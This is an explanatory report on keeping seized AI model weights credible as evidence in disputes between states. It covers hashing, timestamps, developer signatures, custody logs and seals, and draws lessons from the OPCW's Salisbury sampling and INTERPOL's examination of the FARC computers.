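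The tree matters more for secrecy than for saving space, since a plain list of all 500,000 hashes would take up only 16 megabytes. A seizing party may refuse to hand out a complete model that could help someone build a weapon, and the accused party may object to its property circulating. With the tree, a laboratory can receive a single layer and still confirm that it belongs to the exhibit whose root everyone saw months earlier. But the laboratory can't run the model from one layer, so it can't use this check to assess the model's abilities.

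An observer can also test whether the seizing party still holds the data used to compute the root by requesting random blocks. If 1 per cent of the blocks no longer matched, a sample of 300 blocks (1.2 gigabytes) would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The same sample would catch a change to a single block only about once in 1,700 attempts, so someone has to read the complete file at least once.

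### Dating the first hash

Anyone can compute a hash today and claim to have computed it last year. To prevent disputes over the date, the seizing party sends the hash, but not the weights, to a timestamping service, which adds the time from its own clock, signs the hash and time together, and returns the result.

Bradford and Ray trace the method to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, whose schemes depend on a trusted third party. A government could press that party to backdate a timestamp. One of Haber and Stornetta's schemes makes this harder by including the hash of the previous timestamp in each new one, so anyone who inserts a false entry has to change all the later ones. In 1995 their company, Surety, began printing in the New York Times a value that summed up the week's entries, so rewriting the record would have meant replacing newspapers in libraries.

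A rival state will distrust a timestamping service in the seizing party's own country, so it would be sensible to use services in several countries, including one that the accused state relies on, and to place the hash on a public blockchain. No government controls Bitcoin's record, although its rules allow a block's stated time to run up to about two hours ahead of the actual time.

The seizing party can publish the hash long before it makes an accusation. Suppose it raids a data centre on 1 March, publishes the manifest's hash on 2 March and accuses the other state on 1 June. Anyone who receives the exhibit in June can check it against the published hash. A match rules out alteration during those three months, when analysts had learned what the model could do and may have wanted it to appear more capable. It doesn't rule out alteration before the hash was published, and the accused party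 will say that is when it happened. Publishing the hash from the site would shorten the gap between seizure and publication to little more than the time it takes to read the files.

Early publication can also warn the accused party. If the seizing party published the hashes of individual files, the accused could look them up in its own records, learn which model it had lost and delete the related logs. The manifest's hash reveals much less. The seizing party can hide even that hash by hashing it together with a long random number, which it keeps secret until the accusation.

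An accuser could also cheat by publishing hashes of twenty versions of a model and later revealing only the version that suits its case. Outsiders should therefore ask the accuser to number its published hashes and eventually reveal the version behind each one.

A timestamp sets a latest possible date for the manifest. To set an earliest possible date, examiners can include in the manifest a value that nobody could have known before that date, such as the hash of the newest Bitcoin block. These two dates don't establish the age of the weights, because examiners can write a new manifest for an old file.

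A hash reveals little about what happened to a file before the hash was computed. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vela and Pellicer, 2026) describes a forensic system, built in Spain, that uses a machine-learning model to detect attacks in network traffic. The system runs only the exact model that the laboratory has certified, and it uses a hash to confirm the match. A test on real traffic then showed that the certification software had been training the wrong kind of model, which labelled all legitimate traffic as malicious. The hash check had worked as intended, but the model it confirmed was defective. For seized weights, only hashes that the accused party declared before the seizure could provide a record from before the first hash taken in custody.

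### Signatures by the seizing party and witnesses

Vela and Pellicer point out that a hash can reveal a change to a file but not who is responsible for the file. To show who is responsible, a person signs the manifest, using a secret number called the private key to compute a signature that anyone can check with the matching public key.

Once the seizing party signs the exhibit, it can't easily disown that version later and present another. But its own signature will not persuade a rival that the exhibit is genuine.

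Witnesses should compute the hash on their own equipment before signing, because a witness who copies a number from the seizing party's screen can confirm only what was on the screen. The signature should also cover a short statement of which drive the witness saw, at what time, and who connected it. The most valuable witness is an employee of the inspected site who signs freely. A signature that soldiers obtained from an engineer during a raid would be very weak evidence.

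The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) recommends that readers of signed statements decide whether they trust the signer's identity, then check the signature, and reduce their trust if a claim turns out to be false. Between rival states, deciding whether to trust the signer is the difficult part, because both governments can confirm that a Swiss laboratory's signature is valid while only one of them believes the laboratory.

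### A developer's signature found with the weights

The developer may have signed the model before anyone seized it, though until recently this was rare. In April 2025, Google announced the first stable version of a library for signing models, made with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) (Google, 2025). In June, OpenSSF turned the library's format into a specification called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS).

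*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an OMS signature as a separate file that lists every file of the model with its hash. One signature covers the whole list, so replacing the tokenizer or the configuration invalidates the signature. Developers can sign with a company certificate, a self-signed certificate or a bare key. They can also use Sigstore, a service that spares them from managing a long-term key and records each signing in a public log.

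According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company signs every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check the signatures on IBM's Granite models but still calls the feature experimental. Few users may be checking signatures, since *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, from July 2026, found that verification on the download path remained a manual step. These companies sign models for the public, but a secret military model may have no signature, or one from a private system whose log outsiders can't see.

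A valid OMS signature found with the seized weights shows that someone with the developer's private key signed exactly these files. Unless the seizing party had that key, it can't have altered or fabricated the weights, even before the first hash. Few other kinds of evidence can rule out tampering that early.

However, examiners must know who owns the public key. A forger can create a new key pair and put the developer's name on it, so examiners need a record from before the seizure that links the key to the developer, such as earlier models whose signatures can be verified with the same key.

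A signature also doesn't identify who trained the model. The example in NVIDIA's instructions is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained and NVIDIA signed. Finding a valid NVIDIA signature in a foreign data centre would suggest that someone there had downloaded the model.

### Stolen keys

An agency that can copy weights from a developer's network may also be able to steal the signing key, and a signature made with a stolen key is identical to a genuine one. States have used stolen signing keys before. Stuxnet, the program discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian centrifuges, had components signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. In 2023 Microsoft reported that hackers based in China had obtained one of its signing keys and used it to forge access tokens for email accounts, including those of government agencies.

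A developer can keep its signing key in a hardware device that computes signatures without releasing the key, though intruders may still be able to make the device sign something for them. Developers can also watch Sigstore's public log for signatures they didn't make. If the log contains a signature from 2024, an accused party that blames a thief for it has to explain how the thief got the key by 2024 and why the developer never objected to the entry.

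A dishonest developer can also disown a genuine model by claiming that someone stole the signing key. The developer could even leak the key on purpose to make the claim believable. A signature is much harder to disown if an independent timestamp shows that it existed before the alleged theft.

### The cryptography announcements of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were mathematical and had always existed. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own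 systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

Two days earlier, NIST (2026) had said it remained confident in those standards after assessing research reported by Anthropic. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, takes this research to be Anthropic's published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards, rather than the undisclosed findings. According to the joint statement, the papers and the findings are unrelated. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, tried to infer from the NSA's advice on what to replace which algorithms the undisclosed findings concern, but neither the companies nor the government has confirmed any. The official statements do not show that any particular hash function or signature method is broken.

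An accused party can still use this uncertainty to object that the weakness might affect the exhibit's signatures. The seizing party can't rule this out for older algorithms without knowing which ones the companies mean. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, which only people with access to classified information can answer. If the United States were the seizing party, a rival would probably assume that the NSA knew and could have forged signatures for years.

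The seizing party can make forgery harder by signing the manifest twice, once with an established algorithm and once with a post-quantum standard, because a forger would then have to break both. NIST published two suitable post-quantum standards in 2024: ML-DSA, which uses lattices, and SLH-DSA, whose security depends only on hash functions. Newer schemes are riskier. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system yet used.

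When keys are held in hardware, version 1.1.1 of the OMS library accepts only elliptic-curve ones. These are not post-quantum, so the second signature would need other software. Printing the manifest's hash in newspapers in several countries dates the manifest without a signature algorithm, relying only on the hash function and the newspaper archives.

### Renewing old timestamps

A dispute between states can last for decades, and a timestamp may not stay reliable for that long. If by 2040 anyone can forge signatures under a 2026 algorithm, they can also make a false timestamp dated 2026 that readers can't tell from a real one.

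The seizing party can keep a timestamp useful by renewing it while the old algorithm is still secure. In 2030, for example, it can have the 2026 timestamp itself timestamped by a service that uses a newer algorithm. A reader in 2040 checks the newer timestamp first. It proves that the older one existed in 2030, when nobody could yet have forged it, so the 2026 date still counts. The seizing party can repeat this as often as necessary, but each renewal only works if it happens before the previous algorithm becomes insecure.

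An internet standard from 2007, the Evidence Record Syntax, distinguishes two cases. If only the signature algorithm is ageing, renewing the timestamp is enough, and the timestamping service handles a few kilobytes at most. If the hash function is ageing, somebody has to read all the evidence again and hash it with a newer function, since a forger might otherwise find a different file that matches the old hash. This can take days for an image of a large storage system and may mean breaking the seal on a reference copy. A seizing party can avoid this by computing and timestamping both SHA-2 and SHA-3 hashes at the start, because the exhibit still has a dated hash if one hash family fails.

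Governments may learn of a weakness well before the public does, as they did in 2026. Renewing timestamps on a fixed schedule, every few years, is therefore safer than waiting for an announcement.

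## Custody records, seals and duplicate samples

Anyone with a dated hash can detect later changes to the data, but it takes a custody log to show who held the drive, opened its bag or made extra copies. Until examiners compute the first hash, the log and the seals are the only protection against an accusation of tampering.

### From labelling to return

The officer who finds a drive should number it before anyone moves it and include the number in the photographs. Each copy needs its own number that refers to the original, such as W-1/C2 for the second copy of drive W-1. The drive then goes into a bag with a numbered seal. A device that stays switched on also needs shielding from radio signals. Guttman, White and Walraven warn in *Digital Evidence Preservation* (2022), a NIST guide for people who store evidence, that outsiders may be able to change the evidence over a wireless connection.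 During transport, one named person should stay with the bag and sign for it at both ends.

ISO/IEC defines the store as a secure place, which should be free of magnetic fields, dust, vibration and moisture. For the copies, Guttman and colleagues recommend a system with no internet connection, a separate account for each user and a log of every access, plus a backup that a fire at the main site can't reach. They also estimate that unpowered media stay readable with very high confidence for less than one year on a solid-state drive, less than two on a hard disk and 20 on tape. A solid-state drive from a data centre could therefore lose data in a locked store with its seal intact. Examiners should image such a drive early, even if they hope that an international commission will one day open it.

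Whoever opens the bag should compare the seal with its photograph, cut it in front of witnesses, keep the pieces, and apply a new seal with a new number. The log should also list each working copy an analyst receives.

Police may return a drive to its owner after imaging it, but a seizing party should keep the drive as long as the dispute lasts. The custody log ends only when someone returns or destroys the item. UNODA's *Procedures for sample collection, handling, storage, transport, and analysis*, the United Nations' guidance for investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks, likewise extends the chain of custody to the destruction of the samples.

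### What a log entry should contain

ISO/IEC 27037 has an annex on the minimum documentation for transferring evidence. The annex is informative, which means that it gives guidance and sets no requirements. Guttman and colleagues ask for a record of the original source and of how the file was created or reached the police, and they consider ordinary check-in and check-out records sufficient for physical items. Those records assume a reader who trusts the evidence store. For a hostile reader, each entry should contain:

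- the item's number, with the drive's serial number or the file's size;
- the date, time, time zone and place;
- the names, employers and signatures of the person who released the item and the person who received it;
- the reason for the transfer and the name of whoever approved it;
- the seal's number and condition, before and after;
- any hash computed at that step, with the hash function and the software;
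- any accident or change, who caused it, and why.

The log below follows one drive, which holds 2 terabytes of weights, through the first nine days after a raid.

| No. | Time (UTC) | Event | Released by | Received by | Seal | Hash of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 March, 08:40 | Officer A removes drive W-1 from server 14 and seals it in a bag | Site engineer | Officer A | 40211, new | None yet |
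| 2 | 1 March, 10:15 | Officer A hands over the bag at the airfield | Officer A | **No signature** | 40211, intact | None yet |
| 3 | 1 March, 16:35 | The bag reaches the laboratory | Courier B | Custodian C | 40211, intact | None yet |
| 4 | 2 March, 09:00 | Examiner D opens the bag before two witnesses and images the drive | Custodian C | Examiner D | 40211, cut | 7c1e… |
| 5 | 2 March, 21:30 | Examiner D reseals the drive and returns it | Examiner D | Custodian C | 40212, new | 7c1e… |
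| 6 | 9 March, 10:00 | Analyst E collects working copy W-1/C2 | Custodian C | Analyst E | 40212, intact | 7c1e…, matches |

Nobody signed for the drive between 10:15 and 16:35 on 1 March. That is long enough to write 2 terabytes even at 100 megabytes per second, so somebody could have replaced the weights. The seizing party can answer that seal 40211 was intact on arrival, but it then matters whether anyone could have opened and closed that type of seal without leaving marks. That question would be much less important if the courier had signed for the drive.

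The same gap on 5 March would matter far less, because outsiders could recompute the hash of the image and confirm that nobody had changed it since 2 March. They still couldn't rule out a secret copy, because copying changes neither the data nor the hash.

Courier B can't repair the gap by signing entry 2 later. The courier can explain what happened in a new entry, dated the day it is written, and the airfield's camera recordings may support that explanation. If anyone discovered a backdated signature, readers would have reason to doubt every other entry.

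### Logs that outsiders can check

Vela and Pellicer distinguish four levels of custody record. The first is a plain list of who had access. The second links the entries in a hash chain, as Haber and Stornetta did with timestamps, so changing entry 3 breaks the link to entry 4. The third adds digital signatures, and the fourth keeps the record on a distributed ledger, so no single custodian controls it.

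Vela and Pellicer chose the second level for their own system and acknowledge that an administrator can still tamper with the record. Whoever keeps the log can change entry 3 and recompute every later hash in less than a second. The new chain is as consistent as the old one, so only somebody who kept an earlier copy can notice the difference.

Guttman and colleagues want hashes stored where nobody with access to the evidence can alter them, and suggest emailing or printing the hashes. In a police force, another department can hold the printout, but in a dispute between states the holder has to be outside the seizing party's control and should receive the log entries as well as the hashes. A blockchain would also work, but Guttman and colleagues think the overhead is too great for most evidence stores, and Vela and Pellicer report that many such proposals never got beyond laboratory prototypes.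 For a log of a few dozen lines, emailing each new entry to several foreign institutions the same day achieves much the same.

An institution that receives a custody entry by email can later confirm its wording and date, but only a witness who was there can confirm that the courier had the drive. After a raid, a neutral observer may be able to join at the airfield or the laboratory.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors end an inspection by giving the inspected state their preliminary findings and a list of the samples they are taking away. A representative of the state countersigns the document to acknowledge its contents, not to agree with them. This makes the countersignature easier to obtain, because an accused government can permit it without admitting anything. A similar signature on a record of seized weights would make it hard for the government to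 deny later that inspectors left with drive W-1 under seal 40211.

### What seals can show

A tamper-evident seal is meant to show that someone has opened a container, not to keep them out. It works only if people record its number and appearance beforehand and inspect it closely afterwards. In one common design, a bundle of optical fibres runs through the lid and back into a small plastic body. Closing the body cuts some of the fibres at random, so light entering at one end makes a unique pattern at the other, which inspectors photograph. Anyone who cuts the loop then has to reproduce that pattern to avoid detection.

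Cheaper seals offer less protection. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested more than 200 kinds of seal and found that a practised person could defeat most of them within minutes, using ordinary tools. An intelligence service can do the same, so an intact seal that only the seizing party has handled won't persuade a rival that the contents are untouched. It would be better for each side, or a neutral observer, to add its own seal to the same container. The seizing party would then have to defeat a seal that it did not choose and may not have studied.

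Seals and hashes protect against different things. If a seal is broken but the hash still matches a value that outsiders already hold, the data is unchanged, though someone may have copied it. If the seal is intact but the hash doesn't match, a failing drive is a likely cause. Guttman and colleagues advise replacing the damaged file with a backup or using block hashes to find the suspect part.

### How the OPCW handles samples

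The closest existing model between states is the sampling procedure of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors divide a sample into eight portions. According to a fact sheet from the OPCW laboratory, the inspected state receives one as a reference, the inspectors use two for analysis on site, and the other five are available for laboratories elsewhere. The inspected state can therefore repeat the analysis without relying on the inspectors' material. If the OPCW sends samples abroad, at least two independent laboratories must analyse them.

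The OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) describes a rehearsal of the whole process. A laboratory in Singapore prepared an organic liquid as a mock inspection sample, which the team leader split and sealed on 25 January 2003. It then travelled by air and road, under fibre-optic seals, to the OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands, where staff checked the seals and the weights of five vials. They sent one vial each to laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States and locked the other two in an archive that nobody could enter alone.

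Each laboratory also received two other vials. One was a control sample, a similar liquid to which the OPCW had added a known chemical. The other was a blank, which contained no chemical on the Convention's lists. All three vials looked alike, so the chemists could not tell which one came from the inspection. If a laboratory had missed the known chemical or reported a listed chemical in the blank, its other results would have been in doubt.

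All three laboratories identified the chemical in the control sample, found nothing in the blank and reported the same listed chemical in the main sample. One of them also found a second chemical in the main sample after heavily concentrating the liquid. In a real dispute, the accused party could present that difference as a contradiction, so it helps to set in advance the smallest trace that laboratories should report, as the OPCW had done.

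Problems included a container held overnight in an English port by bad weather and another that left for the United States three days late. The OPCW also concluded that its own laboratory needed guards around the clock while it stored real samples. The published chronology includes both delays and their causes, which gives readers less reason to suspect tampering than if they discovered an unexplained night in port.

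Any member state can put forward a laboratory. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 in 24 states, including Russia, China, Iran, Britain and the United States. Four are temporarily suspended and can't receive real samples. To qualify, a laboratory needs outside accreditation and must pass regular proficiency tests on samples whose contents the OPCW already knows. Its last three grades must be at least two As and a B. According to 2026 conference slides from AFAD, Turkey's disaster management agency, this means it can miss only one added chemical in three tests. The tests also cover the chain of custody, as the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains.

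LLNL, the American laboratory that took part in the 2003 rehearsal, points out in *Sample Proficiency Test exercise* that early proficiency tests identified the blank, whereas real samples arrive in three unmarked containers. The tests were easier than real work in that respect. After the rehearsal, the OPCW recommended unmarked vials for the tests as well. No similar network or test appears to exist for laboratories that examine AI models, although an organiser could easily hide a known model among unmarked files.

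States place limits on this system. The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 on the condition that no sample collected in the United States leave the country for analysis. Governments would probably guard the weights of a military model at least as closely.

### The Salisbury samples

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer convicted of espionage, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Britain accused Russia and asked the OPCW to identify the chemical.

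OPCW experts took their own environmental samples at the scene and collected blood from the Skripals and a police officer. According to the OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), the team sealed the samples, brought them to its laboratory on 23 March, and split them in front of a British expert, who received one portion of each. Two designated laboratories analysed the environmental samples and two others analysed the blood. The team also checked the patients' identity documents and obtained portions of the samples that British officials had collected earlier, to compare the results. A body that receives weights from a defector could similarly compare the defector's copy with one it collects itself.

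All four laboratories found the nerve agent. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and described it as very pure, but did not identify who made it. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Peter Wilson* (2018), Britain's ambassador to the OPCW acknowledged that neither the British nor the OPCW analysis identified the country of origin. Britain based that part of its accusation on intelligence about Russia's weapons programme, Russia's record of assassinations and its motive.

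On 14 April the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Moscow had confidential information from a Swiss laboratory, which had found BZ in the samples. BZ incapacitates its victims but seldom kills them. The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Lavrov suggested the United States and Britain might have BZ in their arsenals and said the Soviet Union and Russia had never developed it. If his account had been right, the evidence would have pointed away from Russia.

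Four days later, the OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, answered this attack on the result by explaining that the OPCW laboratory had put 3Q, a chemical used to make BZ, in the control sample, which served as a quality check. He said in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) that two laboratories had correctly reported the 3Q and that it had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. His explanation fits the procedure the OPCW had rehearsed in 2003, in which every laboratory received a control sample containing a known chemical.

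Few outsiders could check the explanation. The OPCW does not give member states the laboratories' full reports, because these might reveal which laboratories did the work. *Novichok between opinion and fact* (Arms Control Law, 2018) quotes a spokesman for the Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland as saying that its contract with the OPCW prevented it from confirming or denying anything. Secrecy protects a laboratory from pressure before it reports, but here it also prevented a laboratory that might have been able to settle the matter from commenting.

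People who organise tests on seized weights could avoid this problem. Before sending out the files, they could write a note recording which one is the control and what they did to it, add a long random number to the note, and publish a hash of the result. If someone later presented the control as a real finding, they would release the note, and anyone could check that it was written before the dispute.

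Russia did not accept the results. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin* (2018), its ambassador said that specialists needed the chemical and spectral data to reach final conclusions, and claimed that the OPCW had given these data only to London. Wilson said that every member state had received the same report as Britain. The request for data was reasonable, since a chemist can't check an identification from the conclusion alone. But releasing the spectra would probably not have satisfied Russia, because Shulgin also demanded access to the victims and to all the information Britain held, and according to Wilson the Russian embassy had already announced that Russia would accept the results only if its own experts took part.

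Sound custody did not persuade Russia, and Britain's closest allies had already expelled Russian diplomats in late March, before the laboratories reported. Custody probably mattered most to governments that had not yet taken a side. Russia's strongest argument with them was that it had been shut out of the investigation.

### Where the comparison fails

A chemical sample shrinks with every test and decays in storage. The OPCW's director-general asked its Scientific Advisory Board how quickly stored samples could degrade, and Timperley and Forman later published the board's advice with a list of the main breakdown products. Copies of model weights neither shrink with testing nor decay in storage. According to Guttman and colleagues, a copy with a matching hash is as good as the original as evidence of the data. A seizing party can give copies to the accused and to ten laboratories and still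 lock away several sealed reference copies, to be opened only if a result is disputed. INTERPOL sealed disks with images of the FARC computers for this purpose in 2008.

However, everyone who receives a copy receives the whole model. A laboratory that holds 2 terabytes of weights can run them, retrain them and pass them on, whereas analysing a few millilitres of diluted nerve agent doesn't give it a stockpile. Encryption reduces the risk, especially if two people each hold half of the key, as Guttman and colleagues suggest for seized cryptocurrency. They also advise tracking every shared copy so that an order to remove data can reach everyone who has it, but nobody can verify that the holders comply. The OPCW can weigh the unused portion of a sample when a laboratory returns it, but a laboratory that returns a drive of weights may have kept a perfect copy.

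Chemicals can also carry traces of how they were made. In the Salisbury case, Britain took the near absence of impurities as a sign that a highly sophisticated laboratory had produced the agent. A copy of the weights carries no such trace of the server it came from. The seizing party can make unlimited reference copies, but none can replace the single original drive.

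## Third-party examination: INTERPOL and the FARC computers

A seizing party that still has the original drives can ask an outside body to examine them. Colombia did this in 2008 with computers it had taken from the FARC, the country's largest guerrilla group. INTERPOL concluded that nobody had changed the documents on them since the seizure. Ecuador and Venezuela, the governments under suspicion, rejected the result. In 2011, Colombia's own Supreme Court refused to accept the files as evidence.

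### The raid and the accusation

Early on 1 March 2008, Colombian forces attacked a FARC camp 1.9 kilometres inside Ecuador and killed Raúl Reyes, one of the group's seven leaders. According to INTERPOL (2008), the Colombian forces collected three laptops, two external hard disks and three USB sticks between about 5:50 and 7:50 that morning. Ecuador and Venezuela sent troops to their borders with Colombia.

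Over the following weeks, Colombian officials leaked emails that they said came from the devices and implicated both neighbours. The Los Angeles Times article *Interpol data analysis bolsters Colombia claim* describes transcripts, seen by the newspaper's reporters, in which Venezuela offered the rebels money, missiles, a refuge and the use of a port. None of the transcripts showed that Venezuela had delivered weapons or money. The article also notes that the FARC members who wrote the emails might have exaggerated the offers, so even genuine files could give a false picture.

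On 4 March Colombia asked INTERPOL to determine whether anyone had created, modified or deleted user files since the seizure. User files are those that people save themselves, such as documents and photographs, whereas the operating system and other programs create system files automatically. Two days later Colombia's security service, the DAS, also asked INTERPOL to "establish the origin" of the information. INTERPOL agreed to examine whether the files had changed, but not who had written them or whether they were true.

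### How INTERPOL examined the devices

INTERPOL borrowed one examiner each from the Australian and Singaporean police. Neither read Spanish, so the contents of the files could not influence them, and during the assignment they reported only to INTERPOL. They received the devices in Bogotá on 10 March, photographed them and noted their serial numbers. They used their own equipment to make two sets of forensic images and confirmed that the hashes of the images matched those of the devices. They returned the devices on 12 March. By the next day, one set of images was under seal in an evidence safe. They used the other set for the analysis.

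The devices held 609.6 gigabytes of data, too much to analyse during the visit, so the examiners continued at their usual workplaces. Two Colombian police officers took the image disks there by diplomatic pouch, leaving Bogotá on 25 March and arriving two days later. The officers worked for the accusing government, but this mattered little because the examiners had already hashed the images and could detect any change.

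Other parts of the design were weaker. Each of the two examiners analysed a different four of the eight devices, so no device had the second, independent analysis that the OPCW requires for samples it sends abroad. INTERPOL did have them explain their methods to outside forensic experts before it published the results. The body of its public report gives neither the hash values nor the hash function. If INTERPOL had published the values, Ecuador could have used them to check any copy that Colombia released later.

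Critics could also use the agreement between INTERPOL and Colombia to attack the examination. It made the results and the data Colombia's property, and it required the experts to act "in close consultation" with Colombian officials. INTERPOL's constitution does forbid its staff to take instructions from governments, and INTERPOL paid the experts' travel costs itself. But only Colombia received the full technical analysis, which included a comparison between the files on the devices and 18 documents that Colombia had selected. Outsiders could not tell whether those 18 included the leaked emails.

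Even the number of devices differs between records. INTERPOL's letter of 5 March mentions three computers and three USB sticks, while Colombia's reply the next day adds two hard disks. The Supreme Court later counted nine devices. INTERPOL explained that the police had numbered nine items but that one of them, number 29, did not store data. The first letter may have omitted the two hard disks by mistake. An inventory published on the day of the raid would have prevented any suspicion that someone had added them later.

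### The first two days

INTERPOL found that an officer of a Colombian anti-terrorist unit had opened all eight devices directly, without imaging them first or using write blockers. The direct access ended at 11:45 on 3 March, when the computer forensics unit of the Judicial Police took over. For about 52 hours after the raid, Colombia had the devices but no forensic copy. INTERPOL judged that the officer's direct access broke internationally recognised principles, but that the forensics unit's later work followed them.

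The officer left many traces. The laptops' operating systems recorded a shutdown on the morning of 3 March, and the disks and USB sticks showed that they had been connected to a computer. INTERPOL counted 48,055 files whose timestamps showed effects of this access. The table shows INTERPOL's figures, totalled by type of device.

| Devices | Files created | Files accessed | Files modified | Files deleted |
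|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three laptops | 2,341 | 2,716 | 6,578 | 850 |
| Two external hard disks | 5,464 | 24,945 | 2,769 | 1,997 |
| Three USB sticks | 63 | 240 | 34 | 58 |
| Total | 7,868 | 27,901 | 9,381 | 2,905 |

All the files in the "created", "modified" and "deleted" columns were system files. User files appeared only in the "accessed" column, meaning someone had opened or read them. Examiners would expect this pattern if an officer had browsed the documents while the computers updated their system files as usual. INTERPOL "found no evidence" that anyone had created, modified or deleted user files after the seizure.

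Ronald Noble, INTERPOL's secretary general, said in a press release issued with the report that anti-terrorist units everywhere tend to read seized devices at once to prevent the next attack (INTERPOL, 2008). Copying devices first can cause a real delay, since INTERPOL's own imaging took three days. But one of the USB sticks held only 2 gigabytes, so the officer could have copied it in minutes and then read the copy.

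### What timestamps can prove

To reach their conclusion, the experts extracted the timestamps of every file, separated user files from system files, and checked the clocks of the three laptops. A file on an external disk usually gets its dates from the computer the disk is connected to.

A timestamp alone is weak evidence, because anyone can set a computer's clock back to February, save a document and then correct the clock. But this usually leaves other traces. Microsoft Word, for example, creates a temporary copy when someone opens a document. NTFS, the standard Windows file system, keeps a second set of dates for each file, which simple date-changing tools do not alter. It also numbers files, so a document dated 2006 may look suspicious if the files with neighbouring numbers date from March 2008. A forger would have to make all these records consistent. INTERPOL did not publish which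 traces its experts had checked, and it withheld the names of their tools.

The experts also found 2,779 files with creation dates in 2009, which was still in the future. One was on a laptop and the rest were on the two external hard disks. Some files had modification dates as late as October 2010. INTERPOL concluded that the files were older and came from machines whose clocks were wrong, and it advised Colombia not to rely on the files' dates. This explanation is plausible, since a forger would be unlikely to choose a future date, and all the misdated files on one of the disks were music, videos or images.

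These files also show a weakness in the evidence from the disks and sticks. If a Colombian officer had connected a disk to an office computer whose clock was set to February, new documents saved to the disk would have had February dates. The record of the clock change would have been on that computer, which was not one of the eight exhibits. The laptops were better evidence than the disks because a forger working on a laptop would have left traces on it.

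INTERPOL's wording became stronger as the dispute went on. Its experts first reported finding "no evidence" of changes to user files, which is well supported. Later in the same report, they concluded that nobody had made any such changes, and Noble told reporters that there had been "no tampering with any data". By June, INTERPOL was saying that its experts had excluded the possibility. The lack of traces is strong evidence against clumsy changes by a hurried officer, but much weaker evidence against changes by a skilled specialist with 52 hours to work.

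### The objections and INTERPOL's reply

Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, called the examination a "clown show", according to the Los Angeles Times. Ecuador's foreign minister, María Isabel Salvador, said the files had no judicial validity because nobody had safeguarded the chain of custody. INTERPOL had itself confirmed the improper handling she objected to.

Three professors of information technology at Ecuador's Polytechnic University criticised the method at a press conference. ALAI's *More Doubts on Interpol's Laptop Findings* (2008), an opinion piece from a Latin American news agency, reports that they showed journalists how easily anyone can change a document's dates. They argued that traces of such changes would exist only on the original drives, which Colombia still held, and that INTERPOL had examined only images of the user files. This part of their argument was wrong, because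 INTERPOL's experts had made complete images directly from the devices and could examine the system files as well.

The professors had a stronger case about the first two days. They said INTERPOL could not know what Colombian officials had done between 1 and 3 March, and that its conclusion depended on trusting Colombia's sincerity. That understates the evidence from the system files, but there was no image or hash from before the officer's access to compare with the disks. The professors also asked INTERPOL to release a copy of the disks to independent analysts, but under the agreement the data belonged to Colombia.

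On 10 June Ecuador's foreign ministry issued a press release after meeting INTERPOL officials in New York. It suggested that INTERPOL had not established whether the devices came from the camp or belonged to Reyes, and that there was no evidence that the files had *not* been changed. INTERPOL (2008) replied three days later that it had satisfied itself about the devices' origin and ownership by reviewing Colombia's documents and hearing a classified briefing. INTERPOL therefore relied on the accuser's account of where the devices came from, and Ecuador could not examine the briefing.

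On the second point, INTERPOL replied that if nobody had changed a file, there would be no evidence of a change. That is true, but a forger who left no traces would produce the same result. INTERPOL argued more convincingly that an unaltered document can still be false, so Ecuador could have accepted the forensic findings and disputed what the FARC had written. INTERPOL then weakened its position as a neutral examiner by telling Ecuador to complain to the FARC instead and to control its "repeated tendency to attack INTERPOL".

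INTERPOL could fairly point out that no member country had objected to the examination beforehand, and that Noble had offered to visit any country with concerns. Only Colombia had asked for a meeting. But he had offered only to explain INTERPOL's work, not to give Ecuador's own experts a copy of the files.

### The Supreme Court's ruling

On 18 May 2011 Colombia's Supreme Court declined to open a criminal investigation of Wilson Borja, a former congressman accused of links to the FARC largely on the basis of the Reyes files. The court summarised its reasons in a later judgment, Corte Suprema de Justicia's *SP12158-2016* (2016). The forces that collected the devices had no judicial police powers and had disregarded the constitution, Colombia's treaties on judicial cooperation and its codes of criminal procedure. One of those treaties was with Ecuador, whose authorities had taken no part in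 collecting the evidence.

*El valor probatorio del material recaudado durante la 'Operación Fénix'* (Gómez, 2016), a law thesis on the case, quotes the 2011 ruling. The court held that the failure to follow these rules was so basic that the constitution made the evidence automatically void. It therefore excluded the files without having to find that anyone had altered them. According to the news site Colombia Reports, the court also excluded the files because it could not verify the alleged emails, which were in Word documents that named no sender or recipient.

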